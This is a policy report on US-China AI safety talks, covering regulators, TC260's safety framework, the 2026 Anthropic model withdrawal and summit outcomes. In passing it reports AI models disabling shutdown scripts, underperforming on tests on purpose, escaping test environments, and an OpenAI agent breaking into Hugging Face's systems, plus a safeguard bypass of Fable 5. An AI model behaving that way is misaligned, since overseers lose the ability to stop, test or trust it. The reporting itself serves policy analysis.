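# Whether China's regulators should join international AI safety negotiations, and what US-China dialogue on AI would require

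## Who regulates AI in China and the United States, and what kinds of talks exist

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The two governments regulate those companies by different methods and through agencies that rarely match one another. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a standing dialogue on AI. Officials preparing for it must decide whether to negotiate on AI safety at all and, if so, whom to send. That decision depends largely on what each agency can do. Some agencies can examine a model and others can block its release, but neither government has one that can do both for frontier risks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies of both countries.

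### The Chinese agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public-facing AI services. It has authority over online information, algorithms, content security and data, and it has close ties to the Communist Party's leadership. Zhuang Rongwen, who has run the CAC since 2018, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds a position on the party commission that oversees it. For that reason, the Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly.

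China's ministries have more influence over the AI industry than over any particular model. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and shapes innovation strategy, and one of its vice ministers has at times represented China at international AI safety meetings, including the 2025 meeting in Paris. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, steers investment and data-centre construction. It has gained influence over AI policy, including over AI firms' overseas restructuring, but has little to do with the safety of frontier models. The police and state-security ministries contribute enforcement and intelligence. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others.

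Two further bodies matter to foreign counterparts because their work most resembles AI safety work. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. Its guidance does not by itself bind companies. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* noted that the ethics and safety guideline TC260 published in May 2026 created no new rules.

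The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 around the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a government institute, and its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The association has no regulatory power and does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

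### How a Chinese model reaches the public

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before offering the public a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The file goes to the provincial cyberspace office and then to the national CAC. The assessment focuses on training data and the answers users will get, with unlawful political content a high priority. The Asia Society describes this filing and registration system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI in China, and notes that the CAC works on it with technical bodies such as the national computer emergency response team.

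Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible notice and to add a hidden mark to the file's metadata.

Beijing has built up its AI rules piece by piece and has not passed one general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' overview, calls this a "small-incision" approach. It lists rules that China introduced or brought into effect in 2026 on AI agents, companion services that imitate people, synthetic media and labelling. It also reports that the authorities have turned from writing rules to supervising companies. The 2023 measures leave one large gap because they do not apply to models that a company or institute develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

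### What the AI Safety Governance Framework contains on loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intent in ways they cannot reliably stop. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the fullest official Chinese treatment of it, but the document has no legal force and no company can be fined under it. The committee released it on 14 September 2026, after version 1.0 in 2024 and 2.0 in 2025, so analyses that cite version 2.0 are out of date on the details. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters, so the text is a fair guide to what the regulator thinks.

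TC260 warns in the preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. One of the five governing principles, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

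The list of risks is more concrete. A model pursuing a task may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes cases reported in the industry. Some models kept working after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether operators can interrupt a model and whether safety tests work.

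Most of these risks also worry Western safety researchers, so negotiators on both sides have common text to start from. The same list also includes the risk of countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, so a Chinese delegation can cite the framework on that subject too.

The framework's weak point is enforcement. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, explains that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A Chinese official can cite the framework as evidence that Beijing takes loss of control seriously, but would find it much harder to cite a legal duty that makes a laboratory test for it.

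### The American agencies

The US body closest to a frontier-model tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or block its release.

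CAISI's position has been shaky throughout 2026. In April, according to the Asia Society, the White House pushed out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its model evaluations, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* also noted. A House committee advanced a bill that month to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader. PBS News' version of the same wire story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It called the body the Center for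 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for CAISI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, has legal authority. It administers export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can inform a company by letter that an activity now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish these "is-informed" letters, that they rest on a finding that the activity may involve weapons of mass destruction, and that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

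Other expertise is spread across government agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) has expertise in offensive and defensive cyber operations. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full. The order gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. First, security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Second, agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days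 before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also help choose those partners.

The order's threshold covers only cyber capability, not biological misuse or loss of control. The order does not name CAISI, although it gives NIST's director a consulting role. It also rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. A second analysis at Just Security argues that the president had no choice on that point, because a permit system not authorised by statute would fail in court.

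The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In October, Conner was still asking basic questions about the framework in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Anyone planning joint tests with China would need to know the answer.

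### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the government showed what it could do without a licensing law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

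On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) identifies the Bureau of Industry and Security as the issuing office. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

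The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and agencies. The group had more than 100 members, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and a team to work on shared priorities.

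It is hard to judge from outside whether the danger justified the step. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that CAISI's researchers thought the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the step had harmed Anthropic, and the government had not published its reasoning. Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to block an unsafe model, but objected that no transparent statutory process governed the decision.

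The effect on other companies is easier to see. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after officials agreed in July. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the government's programme does not require approval. The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the result de facto licensing. That description seems right for the largest American laboratories, although a company could still refuse to comply and test the arrangement in court.

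### Why the difference matters for talks

China has binding AI rules, most of which cover content and services offered to the public. The United States has little federal law on frontier models, but its government has a great deal of informal leverage over a few laboratories.

This affects what each side can promise. A Chinese official can offer a procedure that already binds companies, but it was designed to address a different problem from the one that worries safety researchers. An American official may be able, within hours, to get a laboratory to delay a release, but has no published rule to show a foreign counterpart and no assurance that the next administration will keep the practice. Congress would have to act if Beijing asked for American companies to be bound by law, and the CAC would first have to turn guidance into a requirement if Washington asked for proof that Chinese laboratories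 test for loss of control.

Neither the Chinese filing rule nor the American order gives a regulator the right to inspect a model that a company uses only internally, although some of the incidents TC260 describes happened during testing.

### Tracks, and kinds of agreement

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government officials, who speak carefully because they can commit their governments. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as academics, former officials and company researchers, who can suggest ideas that no ministry has approved but cannot make commitments for a government. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, with the officials usually attending in a private capacity.

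Informal talks can contribute to official ones. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit those meetings with helping to prepare the first official session in 2024 (*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, 2026).

People who argue over "negotiating with China" often have different ideas of what the talks are meant to produce.

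| Kind | What the parties take on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | They meet and exchange views; neither owes the other a result | The standing US-China talks on AI |
| Confidence-building measure | They take a limited practical step that makes accidents or misreadings less likely, often without legal force | A direct line for reporting AI incidents |
| Standard | Technical bodies agree on how to test, measure or label something; use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | A shared method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks |
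| Treaty | States accept obligations under international law, sometimes with inspections | The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles |

A treaty, in the last row, is much harder politically than the other options. An American president can open a dialogue or set up a hotline on executive authority, but a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Most of the specialists who favour talks ask for much less. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the first official meetings to build a common understanding of the risks, not to negotiate specific outcomes. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in remarks collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, work on shared terms and a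 way to communicate about incidents. An official who thinks a treaty with the other side is unachievable or unwise can still accept all of these proposals.

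## What official talks have produced since 2023

American and Chinese leaders have agreed three times to start official talks on AI, in November 2023, May 2026 and September 2026. Officials met once after the first agreement, in Geneva, and once after the second, in New York. In September both governments promised another exchange for November 2026. The concrete results so far are two short understandings about keeping humans in charge of weapons decisions and an agreement to set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents.

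### Woodside, November 2023

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, at a time of poor relations. They restored contact between their militaries and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

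Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper he believed both men were convinced of the need for cooperation and had authorised it. He also thought their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected a long process. Sullivan was recalling events from the American side and has a stake in the policy. Almost three years passed before the two governments agreed to set up an emergency line, which fits his account, though Washington was the reluctant party for part of that time.

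### Geneva, May 2024

The first official session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large US delegation arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese delegates dismissed the worry about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as an American effort to hold China back. The newspaper did not say which delegation the four belonged to. The only participant it named, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the State Department, so the account may lean towards the American view.

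Former American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegates reacted as they did. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders were less concerned than Americans with artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, and cared more about spreading AI through the economy, so talk of extreme risks seemed abstract to them. He adds that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Remler doubts that China was uninterested in artificial general intelligence or unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely and complain openly about their shortage of computing power.

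If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials should engage more as the risks become concrete, and technical evidence would help persuade them. If Remler is right, the delegates in Geneva understood the American concern well enough but had other reasons for avoiding it, and more evidence would change little unless Beijing also gained something from the talks. Official Chinese writing has since shifted as would be expected if Sullivan is right. TC260's latest safety framework covers loss of control at length, but it doesn't commit China to sending a delegation to discuss the subject with Americans.

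Sun (2026) gives a more positive Chinese account of the meeting in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre. Sun recalls discussion of AI risks, global governance and matters of mutual concern, and treats the session as the moment when AI became a standing item in talks between the two governments. That description is too generous, because no second session followed for more than two years.

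American assessments are less positive. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute the stall in talks partly to who was on the delegations, and want future ones to pair senior officials with real technical experts.

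### The gap, November 2024 to spring 2026

Biden and Xi reached one substantive understanding on AI, in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the first substantive joint statement by the two presidents on the security risks of AI. It came from the leaders rather than from the dialogue they had set up to discuss such risks, which had met only once, six months earlier.

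Then the official talks lapsed. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue them but found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 without reviving the dialogue. As of May 2026, the Geneva meeting was the only official session the two countries had held on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without talks while frontier models advanced and incidents multiplied.

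The change of administration explains most of this gap, but the dialogue was already weak before Trump took office. Biden remained president for eight months after the Geneva meeting, and his officials held no second session with their Chinese counterparts in that time.

### Beijing, May 2026

The subject returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5, which Washington withdrew in June. People in industry and government saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of banks, hospitals and governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of large American banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses, and afterwards advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release, the Los Angeles Times reported. This helps explain why the Treasury secretary became the lead American official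 on AI safety talks with China.

Both governments were cautious before the summit. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 7 May about plans for AI talks and who would lead the Chinese side, the spokesperson had "no information available at this time". Three days later a senior American official told reporters that Washington wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided its form or how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks on AI governance and believed most of them thought of AI as a winner-take-all race.

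Trump then travelled to Beijing, the first US president to visit China since 2017. The two governments came with different aims:

- Bessent proposed a protocol to keep powerful AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups.
- China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which left room for a wider agenda.
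- Beijing also wanted to prolong the truce in the trade war and head off new tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026).

Bessent's proposal was narrower than the American agenda in Geneva, but in one respect it was harder for China to accept. Leading Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer cannot keep a model from criminals once its weights are public. A strict protocol would therefore have required more of Chinese companies than of the American companies that keep their best models closed.

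The summit produced an agreement that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May and said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026) noted that Bessent had already announced the dialogue. Guo's statement included no date, lead agency or agenda. He spoke of developing AI and improving its governance, whereas Bessent had spoken of keeping it from dangerous groups.

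### New York, September 2026

Four months passed between the agreement and the first session. In July, Reuters reported plans for a September meeting on the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by US-China competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) added that Bessent would lead for the United States and that these would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

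Officials held the 20 September session as part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations in New York, so it was less separate than that description suggests. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic talks with the United States, led the Chinese delegation to that round. Neither he nor Bessent heads an agency that tests or regulates AI models.

Little is public about what the officials said about AI. China's commerce ministry described the meeting four days later, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, listed subjects the two sides had agreed on, such as tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. On AI, he said only that the two sides had held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism and would stay in close communication through it on follow-up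 work. This was the first AI dialogue in the trade consultations, but other Chinese writers count the Geneva meeting as the first of the intergovernmental dialogue.

More is known about the American aim. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. This was a more modest request than the May protocol, because a government can warn another about an incident without restricting any company's models.

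That week, Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI while his officials discussed them with China. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder how far Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke for the president. Trump partly resolved that doubt at the summit that followed, where he approved the channel Bessent had sought.

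### Washington, September 2026: two accounts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on the 25th. A few hours later, China published its list of eight points through Xinhua, first in Chinese as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) and then in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the Chinese list with the American fact sheet as quoted and summarised in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

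| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
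| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Announced | Absent |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods | Included | Included |
| Coal purchases, rare earths and refined petroleum | Included | Absent |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The two AI passages are almost the same except for the name of the technology, so negotiators probably agreed on the wording. They did the same elsewhere. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, issued after the Beijing summit, described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", while in September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

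The mismatch over "super intelligence" therefore looks deliberate. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, but China never used it in its own list. Asked about the change, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice and attaches importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the reply politely avoided adopting the term.

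The White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which may not exist yet. This difference does no harm in a political announcement, but it could cause trouble in a working document. If an ordinary chatbot or a narrow cyber tool caused a serious accident, an official who read "SI incident" in the researchers' sense could conclude that the channel did not cover it. The simplest remedy would be a line in the channel's rules stating that "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing.

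The American and Chinese texts also differ on timing. The American text says "by November", which allows an earlier meeting, whereas the Chinese text says the next dialogue "will be held in November this year". Yonhap interpreted the American wording as a reference to the meeting that Trump and Xi expected to hold that month in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between the leaders could count as the next exchange, and officials would not need to hold a separate session.

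Both passages leave out most of the details needed to organise the dialogue. They do not name the officials who will lead it, say how often it will meet or define an incident. Neither mentions Bessent's idea of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, or testing and loss of control, which had been the main American concern in Geneva.

After the eight points, the Chinese list also includes an agreement by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Since Beijing listed this separately from the AI channel, officials will have to decide which channel to use if an AI system causes a military incident.

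Trump's advisers also set limits on the dialogue with China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it must not "drift toward global governance", which many other countries hope such talks will lead to.

The Trump-Xi summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the working groups that could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the AI dialogue would matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce. Whether they are right depends on whether the talks continue, which nobody could know the day after the summit.

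### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they showed warmth in public, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The United States had tightened its chip rules just before the meeting.

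EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the APEC leaders the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because Trump was rejecting worldwide rules while Xi was asking for coordination between two governments, which the White House had already accepted in September.

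Two outcomes on AI have been reported. The better supported comes from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He is a named official who had just returned from the meeting, but he was speaking in a television interview, which is a weaker basis for a commitment than a text issued by both governments.

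The other outcome is an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The report, from a market-news site, does not explain what the guardrails would require or whom they would bind. It adds that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. An official should find "minimum guardrails" in a statement from one of the governments before citing it as an agreed phrase.

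It is also unclear whether the two governments held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The leaders' conversation would fulfill the American promise as Yonhap interpreted it, but would not clearly fulfill the Chinese text, which refers to the next "dialogue" as an event to be held. Evidence of a separate session would include a date, the names of those who led each side and an account from at least one government, a standard the New York session barely met.

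### Which formats have lasted

The separate AI dialogue has the worst record. Officials created it after Woodside, met once and stopped. Neither government lost anything by missing the next session, since the Americans hadn't got the discussion of loss of control they wanted, nor the Chinese relief from export controls. When a new US president took office with little interest in the subject, he had no deadline or unfinished business that required him to continue.

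The trade consultations have proved much more durable, with eight rounds by September 2026. Both governments need them because tariffs return if the truce lapses, and because the ministers who attend can settle disputes worth billions of dollars. Bessent and He Lifeng added AI to those consultations, which gave it a schedule and senior attention. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now stop the safety talks too. The arrangement also makes economic officials responsible for AI, and they will have to bring in people who can discuss how a model fails.

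Short statements by the leaders have also lasted, in a limited sense. The 2024 nuclear statement required no further meetings, so a change of president could not interrupt it. But it gave no official a task, and it did not keep the AI dialogue going. The November 2026 military understanding may have the same weakness unless the two governments assign someone to develop it. The informal Brookings-Tsinghua meetings have gone on longer than any official talks.

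These conclusions rest on only one failure of the separate dialogue and one confirmed AI session in the trade format. Every official step on AI in 2026 also came within about a week of a meeting between Trump and Xi. The New York session took place three days before Xi arrived in Washington, and Guo confirmed the May agreement within days of Trump's departure from Beijing. The leaders' meetings may have done more than the trade consultations to keep AI on the agenda.

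The next meeting is due in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. CSIS had expected four such meetings this year, and Miami would be the fourth. After that, officials may have to hold an AI session without an approaching summit as a deadline, which they have not done since Geneva. They would have a better chance if both governments published the same date for the next session, and the names of the people who will run it, before leaving Miami.

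## Whether China's regulators should be at the table

Influential people in both capitals still doubt that an AI dialogue is worth having. Advocates usually make the case for China's participation in pieces. It is easier to test as one argument:

1. Some of the harms AI can do cross national borders.
2. Either the United States or China could cause such a harm alone.
3. Rules that bind only one of the two countries leave the risk in place and penalise the country that complies.
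4. Lasting governance of these harms therefore needs both countries.

The first two premises hold for a limited set of harms, especially cyberattacks. The third is too strong, and correcting it changes what the talks have to achieve.

### Harms that cross borders

Cyberattacks are the clearest example, because people all over the world run the same software. The Firefox browser's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker in any country could run the same model against users in any other.

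The evidence on loss of control is thinner. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team fought the intrusion with an open model from China because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its attempts to use them for defence. Xiao cites the case to show that both AI risks and their management cross national borders. It is better evidence for the claim about management, because the agent's move from one company's systems into another's falls far short of serious damage in a second country.

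Xiao's example is more persuasive. A government could mistake an AI system's false warning or unplanned cyber action for a deliberate attack and, with little time to investigate, might retaliate, even without a runaway model.

Many other harms are mostly domestic. A country can restrict chatbots for children or retrain workers without anyone else's agreement. Xiao thinks the two governments would find these subjects the easiest to discuss, and she may be right, but neither country has much need for the other's help with them.

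### How far behind Chinese models are

The second premise would fail if Chinese models were too weak to do much damage. Until the summer of 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, and put the gap at about eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

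Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

The most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

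The gap is wider in cyber operations, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October by comparing GLM-5.3 with closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from the six to ten months it had measured in previous internal tests. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions and four to six months behind on tests with public ones.

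These figures all exclude unreleased models, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems could be larger or smaller.

But the premise requires only that a Chinese model be able to do serious harm, not that China have caught up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the best public evidence on whether one can. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected organisations rather than to a major bank.

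Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even a model that does refuse such tasks could lose its safeguards once people download and modify it.

The second premise therefore holds for cyberattacks today. The lag mainly gives American officials time to prepare, since a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in an American laboratory and then, some three to seven months later, in an open-weight Chinese model. Chinese officials have a different reason to worry, because the first laboratory to lose control of a very capable system would probably be American.

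### Rules that bind only one country

American opponents of regulation rely heavily on the third premise. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House technology adviser David Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he considers his hands-off approach essential to keeping American dominance. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent argued similarly against halting AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

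China's own record counts against the broad version of this claim. According to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), China has introduced the world's most extensive AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. But requiring a company to hold back a frontier model for months could cost it far more than requiring it to register a chatbot.

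Rules adopted by only one country also reduce the risk. American companies build the most capable models, so testing those models reduces the danger where it is likely to appear first. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that publishing American research on how to keep models under control could help even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models that people everywhere download.

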